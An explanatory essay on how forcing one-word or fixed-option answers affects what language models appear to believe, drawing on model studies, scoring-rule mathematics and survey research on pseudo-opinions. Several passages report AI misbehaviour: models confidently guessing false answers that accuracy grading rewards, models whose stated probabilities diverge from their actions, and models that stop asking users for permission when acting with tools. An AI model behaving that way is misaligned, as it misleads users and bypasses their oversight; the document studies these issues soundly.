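# Does forcing short, definitive answers distort what a language model reports believing?

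## What counts as a forced answer and as a model's reported belief

Language models are computer programs that continue text, and chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them. People who want to know what a model "thinks" often restrict its reply to one word or one option from a list, or forbid it to answer "it depends". Researchers do this because short answers are easy to count, journalists because they are easy to quote, and other users because they want a straight answer. Many of them then take the reply as the model's belief or value, which is a mistake if the restriction itself produced the answer.

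The Political Compass Test, an online political questionnaire, includes the proposition "The rich are too highly taxed". A user can ask a model for a one-word answer, such as "yes" or "no", offer it the test's four options, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no middle option, or simply ask for its view. The reply to the open question may run to several paragraphs, distinguish income from wealth, argue both sides or decline to take a side. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) shows one model taking three different positions on a single proposition as the instructions become less restrictive.

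Answer format can also change how models answer factual questions about a text. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models a passage in which a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy fears failing because maths is too hard. The models were asked who is bad at maths in three formats: choosing from a list, rating the claim that the boy is bad at maths on a five-point scale, and answering in their own words. Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from the list, strongly disagreed with the claim, and wrote "The boy." Llama 3.1 8B chose the girl, gave the middle rating, and wrote "Neither of them." Mistral 7B chose the boy, but disagreed with the claim and wrote that the passage did not directly support it. The correct answer is the boy, so Gemma was right only in free text and Mistral only with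 the list.

### How a model writes an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software around it draws one, and that token joins the text from which the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

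Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the tokens in order. Once t₁ is "Yes", every later token depends on it. An explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

Many current models write at length before they answer. OpenAI's guide for developers describes "reasoning tokens", which a model generates before its reply and which the user does not see. There may be a few hundred of them or tens of thousands. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that they are ordinary text, and that developers train the model to put this text in a scratchpad before the final answer. In two of OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, this stage cannot be switched off. Even a one-word answer from these models may follow a great deal of reasoning, so findings from older models that gave their answer first may not apply to them.

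### Six constraints that often travel together

Instructions that demand a definite answer usually bundle several restrictions, and each of them removes something different.

| Constraint | Typical form | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | "Reply with one word only" | Reasons and conditions |
| Fixed option list | "Choose A, B, C or D" | Any position the questioner did not list |
| No neutral or "don't know" option | "Agree or disagree?" | Indifference and abstention |
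| Ban on hedging | "Don't say 'probably' or 'it depends'" | Marks of doubt |
| Machine-readable format | A schema that admits only "yes" and "no" | Every token outside the schema |
| Answer before reasoning | Reading off the first token | Whatever the model would have worked out on the way |

Hedging expresses doubt about an answer or qualifies it, so "probably yes" still takes a side. Abstention means giving no substantive answer, as in "I don't know". A neutral option such as "equal" or "no difference" is a substantive position between the others. Strictly speaking, a forced choice is a question that accepts only one of the listed options and leaves no way to abstain, qualify or stay neutral. The tax question, with its four grades of agreement, is a forced choice, but the maths question is not because its list includes "undetermined".

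A length limit alone can leave answers largely unchanged. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for a one-word example from each of 96 categories, such as trees, flowers and painters, then repeated the questions without the limit. *Oak* made up 94% of the one-word answers and 95% of the free ones. The figures were 93% and 85% for *rose*, and 81% and 77% for *blue*. Painters were an exception, with Picasso most common under the limit (59%) and Vincent van Gogh most common without it, presumably because the one-word rule favours people known by a single name. The limit also affected comparisons between models. When Parikh ranked them by how unusual their answers were, the rankings with and without the limit correlated only moderately (0.58). Because these questions are uncontroversial and have many acceptable answers, they isolate the effect of length well but provide little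 evidence about contested questions.

Removing the neutral option can have a much larger effect. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they would put first. When the models could also reply "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases across models. A binary question would have turned all of those replies into preferences, making indifference and uncertainty indistinguishable from strong preference in the data.

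A model may not follow an instruction to answer yes or no, but software can force its output to fit a machine-readable format, or schema. As OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains, the software checks after every token which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model would begin its reply with "It", as in "It depends", 70% of the time, with "Yes" 18% and with "No" 12%. A schema that allows only "Yes" and "No" removes "It" and rescales the other two probabilities, so "Yes" rises to 0.18 / 0.30, or 60%. Someone who reads only the output can't tell that the model would most likely have given neither answer.

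How much a schema forces an answer depends largely on how the developer writes it. The developer can include "unsure" among the options, or put a field for reasoning steps before the answer field. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, also describes a separate channel for safety refusals, so a model can still decline a dangerous request. But the model has no comparable way to report that a question is ill-posed unless the developer adds one.

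The most severe form of "answer first" is first-token evaluation, in which researchers skip the written reply and count as the answer whichever option letter the model rates most probable as its first token. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares this letter with what the same models go on to write, and reports that it heavily misrepresents the written answer, especially on sensitive topics where a refusal is likely. This is partly because models can prefer certain option labels regardless of what the options say, as they did in earlier experiments summarised in *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026).

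### Belief without the metaphysics

Philosophers dispute whether language models believe anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a quick argument that they do: models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief, so models have beliefs. The paper then raises the difficulty that a system can represent something without believing it. Truth is the standard of correctness that distinguishes belief from other representations, and a program trained to produce likely or well-received text might have representations with a different standard.

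Experimenters mostly avoid the dispute by defining belief through behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or something to the same effect, when asked directly. If we also count actions, a belief is a stable disposition to assert that something is true or to act as if it were. A *reported* belief is the belief that a particular answer appears to express. A single reply to one wording may not represent the stable disposition well. On value questions, where there may be no truth to believe, we can speak instead of a stance, which is the position the model takes across several equivalent forms of the question.

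Some accounts of belief require more than consistent behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting a model's internal states as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the states should track the truth, fit together logically, work the same way across subjects, and shape what the model does.

Beliefs come in degrees, and a credence expresses that degree as a number from 0 to 1. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 0.8 to each of many claims, about eight in ten of them are true.

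*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economic distinction between stated and revealed preferences to models, and the same distinction applies to beliefs. A stated belief is the answer to a direct question, while a revealed belief is one that an observer infers from a choice. For example, a model states a belief when it answers whether a bridge can bear twenty tonnes, and reveals one when it decides whether to route a twenty-tonne lorry over that bridge. People's statements and choices often diverge, partly because people tend to state ideals and give socially desirable answers.

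### Three yardsticks for distortion

A format effect is any change in a model's answer caused by the form of the question. It counts as a distortion only if it moves the answer away from the one that independent ways of asking or observing the same model agree on. There are three ways to check for distortion, and none is enough alone.

*Agreement across forms* compares a model's answers to the same question asked in different ways. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 48 situations in which an AI assistant is about to do something for a user, such as delete a file. The models were asked whether the assistant should go ahead, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse, and each question came in five equivalent formats. The share of "go ahead" answers varied across formats by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that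 gave steadier answers when asked the identical question five times also tended to shift less between formats, as one would expect if format matters most where the underlying disposition is weak.

If a model's answer changes with the question format, something is wrong, but the change alone doesn't show which format distorts the answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini whether one business model was better than another, twenty times in each of three formats. The model almost always answered "No" to the yes-or-no version, but leaned towards "Yes" on a five-point scale and when asked for a probability. The agreement between the last two formats suggests that the yes-or-no version is the problem, but both use graded scales and may share a bias. A new format can also change the task. Merzlyakova and colleagues note that a model rating several statements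 one by one no longer has to choose between them. Forced formats also don't push answers in a consistent direction. The literature review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes three different results. One group found that models' survey choices become more random after correction for option order and labels, a second found stronger cultural effects without a closed list of options, and a third found that answers were fairly consistent with and without one.

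*Agreement with the truth at the stated confidence* brings in an outside standard, which comparisons between formats lack. It can be measured only when a question has a known answer, which rules out views on tax policy, and when the model states its confidence, which a bare "yes" does not include. It also doesn't establish that a reported number is a belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that someone can sincerely hold a badly calibrated belief, and that a model can report probabilities unrelated to how it decides.

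*Agreement with behaviour or internal signals* addresses that gap. Yamin and colleagues gave models medical cases, asked for the probability of a diagnosis, and in a separate conversation asked what to do. They set two conditions for treating the reported probability as a belief. Once we know it, the model's action should tell us nothing further about whether the patient is really ill:

action ⊥ illness | reported probability

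The first condition is that, among patients given the same reported probability, the model's decision to treat should not depend on who is actually sick. If the model treats the sick more often than the healthy among patients it gives 30%, its actions draw on information that the 30% leaves out. The second condition is that as the reported probability rises, the model's choices should move towards actions that are worth more if the illness is present. This condition is also necessary because a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first. Across four medical settings, the reported probabilities did not fully capture what the models' decisions revealed, but the shortfall was small for the strongest models.

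A model's behaviour can differ much more from its judgement when the setting changes. All ten models in Pochampally's study stopped to ask the user less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The settings differed in several ways, including that the task version never mentioned permission, so the study does not identify the cause.

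Choices can be forced too. Mahajan and colleagues inferred models' revealed preferences from dilemmas with two courses of action. Letting models stay neutral when stating their values, but not in the dilemmas, raised the correlation between stated and revealed rankings, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because the researchers left neutral replies out of the rankings and few decisive replies remained.

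Internal signals have a comparable weakness. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. But people supply the training labels, so the result partly reflects those labels. Honesty tests such as the MASK benchmark face the same problem, since researchers must estimate what a model believes before they can classify a statement as a lie.

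### Why the free answer is not a neutral baseline

Developers train models in how to reply freely, including when to hedge and disclaim, so an unrestricted reply should not be treated as the real answer against which every other format is measured. The free replies that Röttger and colleagues collected were full of phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", which are no more spontaneous than a forced "agree". Training affects even trivial defaults. When told to pick any word and reply with only that word, the models in Parikh's census chose *serendipity* 46% of the time. Parikh also followed several open models through successive stages of training. The largest single step towards the answers that most models share came with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example replies.

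Free-text answers also need interpreting. Pochampally could assign only 1,310 of 1,440 open-ended replies to a decision. In the gender-bias experiments, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models when choosing from a fixed list but the least biased in free text, partly because models abstained more often when they could write freely. Merzlyakova and colleagues used another language model to sort those replies, and it labelled refusals, non-committal remarks and some irrelevant answers "unknown". They caution that the lower scores may reflect a drop in measured bias rather than in the bias itself.

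## What a one-word answer can and cannot carry

Suppose a user asks a model whether a claim is true, yes or no. A truthful model would naturally say "yes" if its credence in the claim is above 0.5 and "no" if it is below. The user can infer from a "yes" only that the credence is above 0.5. Credences of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same answer, even though the first implies a 49% chance of being wrong, by the model's own estimate, and the second a 1% chance.

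A one-word answer also doesn't show what threshold the model used. Suppose that calling a poisonous mushroom edible is nine times as bad as calling an edible one poisonous. A model that minimises expected harm should then call a mushroom edible only if its credence that the mushroom is edible exceeds 0.9. At 0.85, it would answer "no" to "Is this edible?" even though it believes the mushroom is probably edible. A user who assumed a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the model believes the mushroom is probably poisonous.

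### What it costs to read "yes" as certainty

The Brier score puts a number on the loss. It is the squared difference between the probability someone reports and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A model with credence p that reports r has an expected score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) stays the same whatever the model reports, and the last term is zero only when r = p. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if, as here, reporting one's actual credence gives a better expected score than any other report. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) proposes publishing the Brier score or a similar measure alongside accuracy on benchmarks.

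If a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and reports 0.6, its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it answers only "yes" and the reader takes that as certainty, the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.

| Credence | Expected loss if the model reports it | Expected loss if the reader takes "yes" as certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.2499 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
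| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Someone who knows nothing and reports 0.5 for every claim has a loss of 0.25, so reading "yes" as certainty is worse than not asking unless the credence behind the answer is above 0.75. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is harsher because it assigns an infinite loss to being certain and wrong.

A reader who knows from experience how often a model's "yes" answers are right can do better than treating each one as certain. Suppose half of a calibrated model's "yes" answers come from credences of 0.6 and half from credences of 0.9, so 75% of them are right. Reading each one as 0.75 gives an average loss of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for reading each one as certain. Using the credences themselves would give 0.165. The difference of 0.0225 remains because the reader can't tell the weak answers from the strong ones.

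A credence is also useful to people with different stakes. A credence of 0.6 is high enough for someone who would act on anything above 0.5, but too low for someone who needs 0.75. A bare "yes" answers the question for only one threshold. Proper scores reflect this range of thresholds because, as Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, they are mixtures of scores for decisions at single thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight.

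### How small leanings add up

Researchers usually ask many questions and count the answers. Suppose a well-calibrated model has a credence of 0.55 in each of 100 claims, so about 55 of them are true. If it always gives the likelier answer, it says "yes" 100 times. Each answer is the best one available, but a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the model accepts all 100 claims. A second model with a credence of 0.45 in each of the same claims would say "no" 100 times. The two models would seem to disagree about every claim, although their credences differ by only 0.1.

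If the software draws "yes" with probability 0.55, repeated sampling can recover the 55%, but it takes many draws. With 100 draws the standard error is about 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish 55% reliably from an even split. With 1,000 draws it is about 1.6. Sampled answers are also less accurate, because they are right only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% for always saying "yes". Selecting models for accuracy therefore favours always saying "yes", which hides the credence.

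Sampling works only if the probability of each word matches the model's credence, and training can break that match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints measurements of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. The model's answer probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage of training, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the replies they want. Sampling also shows only the relative probabilities of the words that the format allows. If a schema allows only "Yes" and "No", repeated sampling won't reveal that the model would usually have begun with "It depends".

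### Coarse answers and wrong ones

With the usual threshold of 0.5, a "yes" from a model whose credence is 0.6 leaves out how confident the model is but accurately reports which answer it assigns a higher probability. A "no" from the same model would be a distortion, because it would report the answer the model assigns a lower probability.

Limiting a model to two one-word answers loses information because credences can take any value from 0 to 1. Distortion needs a further cause, such as a preference for one option label, a list that leaves out the model's position, or a requirement to give a verdict before reasoning that would have changed it. These causes are possible in theory, but we need experiments to show whether they operate in a particular case.

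In theory, weak leanings should be the easiest for a question format to distort. Suppose a format pushes a model towards "yes", as if it added 0.1 to every credence before the model compared it with 0.5. A credence of 0.45 would now produce "yes", while 0.2 would still produce "no". (With a smooth logistic curve instead of a sharp threshold, the flip would be a matter of probability, but the pattern would be the same.) This pattern fits Pochampally's finding that steadier models shifted less between formats. Because the "yes" at 0.45 looks exactly like a "yes" at 0.95, one-word answers from a single format can't show that the push occurred.

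With the 100 claims at 0.55, no individual answer is distorted, but the total misleads anyone who reads it as a degree of belief. Model surveys that publish only the percentage of "yes" answers can mislead readers in the same way, even when every model answers faithfully.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

If the questioner permits abstention, the scoring determines when a model should use it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

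p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence at which answering starts to pay.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 text misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. One that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. At t = 0, which is ordinary accuracy grading, a wrong answer loses nothing, so the expected score is p and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Ravikumar credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 in work on machines that recognise patterns and may reject an unclear case.

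In a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer always has at least an even chance of being right, so abstaining can be the better choice only if the threshold t is above 0.5. At t = 0.75, a model that follows the rule answers "yes" when its credence in "yes" is above 0.75, "no" when it is below 0.25, and "I don't know" in between. The option to abstain makes "yes" more informative, because credences of 0.51 and 0.99 no longer produce the same answer.

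The choice of t can change how models rank. Ravikumar rescored published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with a penalty of 1 point per error. GPT-4o fell from second place on accuracy to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had answered only a quarter of the questions. All eight scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have come first. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores at a range of thresholds, alongside abstention rates.

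### Does accuracy grading teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues use the t = 0 case to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. The first of their argument's two stages concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used as a classifier, by labelling a statement valid if its probability exceeds some cut-off. If that classifier can't separate true statements from false ones, the model will also generate false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest to get right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

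Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about those birthdays, and the second stage of the argument explains why this hasn't fully worked. Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining earns zero and some guess might earn a point, so abstaining is never the best policy. Of ten influential benchmarks the team examined, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave "I don't know" partial credit at most. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

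The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), proposes "open rubrics", which tell the model how the grader will treat errors and abstentions. It also adds an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered every SimpleQA question twice, and each model abstained if its two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check improved scores at every penalty tested, including zero. The zero-penalty result is weaker evidence than it appears, because in that condition the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

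The proof that guessing wins under accuracy grading is sound and nearly trivial, but it describes the best policy for a test-taker who wants marks. Whether training produces such test-takers is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found that five open models still answered about two-thirds of the time when the person or thing a question was about had been removed. However, GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of SimpleQA questions, even though its developer competes on the usual leaderboards. Developers can evidently train models to abstain without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

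Ravikumar calls this the strongest objection and conjectures in reply that such training helps where a model can detect its own uncertainty, but not where it is wrongly confident. The distinction between selecting models and training them is more useful here. Most benchmarks affect which models developers release, but developers also train models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and rewarding only correct numbers during training changes the model directly. The claim that grading trains models to guess is most literally true for benchmarks used in training.

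Grading may also be only one of several pressures. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to human raters' preference for replies that agree with them, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites an argument that training on human feedback rewards fluent assertion over justified belief. Neither pressure would disappear if every benchmark changed its scoring rule.

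The proposed remedy, a stated confidence threshold t, gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model also needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right and must compare that estimate with t. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) warns that a prompt stating the rule also draws attention to the option of declining. This confound can be large. In Moon's tests on small open models, an instruction naming the reply "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%, while raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed it. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but raises a commercial objection, that frequent abstention would make a chatbot worse to use. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that the categories of right, wrong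 and abstained leave no place for a reply like "I would guess...".

### The case for forcing a choice

Abstention complicates comparisons between models, because two models that know equally much may differ in how willing they are to answer. Psychologists who study perception met this problem long ago, in tasks where a listener must say whether a faint tone was present. In signal detection theory, the standard theory of such tasks, each trial produces an internal impression that varies randomly. Suppose two listeners have identical hearing, so that for both of them the impression averages 0 without the tone and 1 with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. A cautious listener who says "yes" only when the impression exceeds 1.5 detects 31% of the tones and raises false alarms on 7% of the silent trials. A bold listener with a threshold of 0 detects 84% of the tones, with false alarms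 on 50% of the silent trials.

A two-alternative forced choice removes the difference between the two listeners. The experimenter presents two intervals, exactly one of which contains the tone, and the listener must say which. Both listeners choose the interval that gives the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, so each listener is right with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Caution no longer matters because neither listener can answer "I'm not sure". Memory researchers compare forced with free recall for a similar reason.

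Kalai and colleagues report a close parallel in models. Under ordinary SimpleQA instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and declined to answer 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and declined 63.2%. When both were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got more right, 21.8% against 20.2%, so the original ranking had reflected willingness to answer more than knowledge. GPT-5-mini knew somewhat more than its ordinary answers had shown, but guessing also raised its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7% of questions. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so it had mostly been justified in declining. The forced score is better for measuring what information a model holds, and the ordinary score for measuring what it will assert to a user.

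The argument from psychophysics supports only some kinds of forced question. Asking "Is this claim true, yes or no?" resembles the first listening task, in which a listener's threshold still affects the answer. To match the second task more closely, a researcher would show the model two claims, exactly one of them true, and ask which one is true. The researcher would also have to swap the order of the claims, since models can favour a position or a label.

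Perception experiments also rely on response rates over many trials, where random guesses tend to even out. A model that always gives its likelier answer may resolve every near-tie in the same direction, and repetition won't correct that. The method also assumes that there is a signal to detect and a correct answer to check responses against. If a model is indifferent between truthfulness and privacy, as many of the neutral replies in Mahajan and colleagues' study suggest, there is no hidden preference for a forced choice to reveal.

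## What survey research found when people were made to choose

Survey researchers have argued for more than sixty years about how often people, too, have no view on a question before they are asked. When someone says they oppose a policy, the interviewer records the same answer whether the person has held that view for years, worked it out on the spot, or picked a response to get to the next question.

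Researchers use split-ballot experiments to measure how much the form of a question affects the answers. They randomly divide respondents into groups, ask each group a different version of the same question, and compare the answers. Because the groups are alike on average, a difference too large for chance must come from the question. Kalton and Schuman (1982) reviewed decades of this work in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* and pointed out that its main weakness is the lack of any outside record to check opinions against. A split ballot can therefore show that the form of a question matters, but usually not which form is best.

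The form of a question can affect the answers even when there is a fact to report. In one experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, telephone interviewers asked about family income in a series of yes-or-no questions ("more than $5,000?", "more than $7,500?" and so on). One version started at $5,000 and went up until the respondent said "no", and 37.5% of respondents ended up with incomes of $15,000 or more. Another started at $25,000 and went down until the respondent said "yes", and the figure was 63.7%. One possible reason is that some people gave whichever answer ended the series, which would lower reported incomes in the first version and raise them in the second.

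### Opinions on a law that never existed

In the best-known experiment on forced opinions, around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. There was no such act, but a third of respondents took a firm position. Bishop called their answers "pseudo-opinions" (University of Cincinnati news item *Vanity Fair*, 2019).

The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a similar test with two real pieces of legislation, on monetary control and agricultural trade, that almost nobody could have heard of. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share fell to 10% or less. At least two-thirds of the opinions therefore depended on the question not offering that option.

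Surveys treat "don't know" in three main ways. In the standard form, interviewers accept it only from people who volunteer it. A quasi-filter lists it among the answers. With a full filter, interviewers first ask whether respondents have an opinion on the subject, and put the main question only to those who say yes. On real issues, Schuman and Presser found that a full filter typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points over the standard form. Bishop's team found similar increases, smaller on a very familiar topic and larger on an unfamiliar one.

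The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, tested a "don't know" filter in 1974 on a question about how the courts treat criminals, and repeated the test in 1982. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the 1974 effects generally reappeared, so they were not limited to the politics of that year.

A different interview procedure would change the one-third rate of bluffing, however. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) asked about three invented issues and attributed the answers largely to pressure from how interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know".

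### Coin flips and educated guesses

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic version of the idea that pseudo-opinions are noise. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews, and some changed back. Converse proposed that on some issues the public divides into people with a fixed opinion and people with none, who answer as if by flipping a coin. He called the second group's answers "non-attitudes".

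If a share s of respondents have fixed opinions and the rest flip a fair coin at every interview, then for a question with two answers

P(same answer in two interviews) = s + (1 − s)/2

With s = 0.4, for example, 70% of people give the same answer twice. The formula has no term for the time between interviews, so the theory predicts as much agreement after four years as after two. If people were really changing their minds, the changes would accumulate, and agreement would be lower after four years. On the question that fitted the theory best, about the government's role in housing and electric power, Converse found that the longer gap made almost no difference.

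Other explanations fit the same pattern. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people with stable views may still give varying answers because the questions are vague. Errors caused by vague questions don't accumulate over time either. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. An unstable answer could thus reflect no opinion, a stable opinion measured badly, or one of several opinions the respondent holds.

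The experiments on obscure and invented laws suggest that people don't answer purely at random. Schuman and Presser found that people's answers were related to their confidence in the government, and respondents' remarks to the interviewers suggested that they had worked out what the law was probably about. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, asked people in Britain about invented legislation, including a "Monetary Control Bill". People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while knowing more about politics had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. The link with interest was stronger when interviewers asked about it first, perhaps because people who had just called themselves interested felt obliged to have a view.

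Sturgis and Smith conclude that respondents look for a likely meaning and then answer in line with their party loyalties and the debates of the day. A pseudo-opinion can therefore carry information about the respondent, such as how far they trust the government, but it is a mistake to read it as a view on the bill. So an answer can be systematic, and even repeatable, without reflecting any belief the respondent already held about the subject of the question.

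### The case against offering "don't know"

Many survey organisations avoid offering "don't know" as an answer, largely because of work by the psychologist Jon Krosnick, even though offering it every time is the obvious remedy if forcing people to choose produces pseudo-opinions.

To answer a question properly, a respondent has to understand it, search memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgement, and match the judgement to one of the answers. Krosnick argued in 1991 that many people satisfice, a term he took from Herbert Simon for settling on something good enough. In weak satisficing, they go through all four steps carelessly and take the first acceptable answer. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgement and choose something that looks reasonable, such as agreeing with a statement or saying "don't know". Krosnick expected more satisficing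 when the question is hard, or when the respondent finds such thinking difficult or has little motivation to do it.

On this theory, people who have opinions may choose "don't know" to avoid the effort of reporting them. *Scale-sensitive response behavior* lists five reasons for choosing it, besides lack of knowledge, that Krosnick and Leandre Fabrigar identified in 1997: mixed feelings when the scale has no middle category, neutral views when it has no neutral answer, failure to understand the question, uncertainty about what the scale points mean, and satisficing.

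Krosnick, Holbrook, Berent and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of no opinion response options on data quality*, tested the theory with nine experiments in three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose "no opinion." People also chose it more often when they answered secretly instead of aloud, when the question came later in the survey, and when they put little effort into answering. These results fit satisficing, although less educated people may also have fewer opinions on policy.

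The stronger evidence is that leaving out a "no opinion" option did not make answers worse on either of the two measures Krosnick and colleagues used, consistency over time and sensitivity to a deliberate change in the question. The people the option would have removed were therefore apparently giving answers about as good as everyone else's. If they had been answering at random, leaving out the option should have lowered consistency. Suppose that 20% of respondents have no opinion and flip a coin, while the other 80% always answer the same way. Without the option, 90% of people will give the same answer in two interviews. If the option removes all the coin-flippers, that rises to 100%.

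This is good evidence against Converse's idea that people without opinions answer as if flipping a coin. It is weaker evidence that the extra answers were opinions on the policy, because someone who always answers out of party loyalty can be consistent about a law they have never heard of.

People can also be persuaded to make more effort while keeping the option to say "don't know". Charles Cannell and colleagues told respondents to think carefully and take their time, gave them feedback, and asked them to sign a promise to answer accurately. In a health study that Kalton and Schuman describe, this combination led people to list about a fifth more items in their open answers and to check records roughly three times as often.

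### Who gives the extra answers

Krosnick's experiments date from around 1990 and used interviewers. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the comparison online with 4,810 Americans. Each person was asked eight questions on policies such as the minimum wage and the federal estate tax, and could choose "support" or "oppose" or skip the question. A randomly chosen half could also choose "don't know".

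Respondents without a "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. Those with the option chose it or skipped the question 2,868 times (15%). Being allowed to skip a question was evidently no substitute for a listed "don't know" option. Among respondents with the option, the rate ranged from about 6% on some issues to 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax. One participant chose "don't know" on the estate tax, later got the same question without that option, and complained that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

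Offering "don't know" changed the share of all respondents who supported a policy much more than it changed the balance between supporters and opponents. Average support among all respondents fell from 67.3% to 58.8%, and on three of the eight issues the majority side lost its majority. On the estate tax, "don't know" became the most common answer. Among people who took a side, the average shift was 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the largest was 3. Krosnick's advice therefore works well for researchers who want only the ratio of supporters to opponents.

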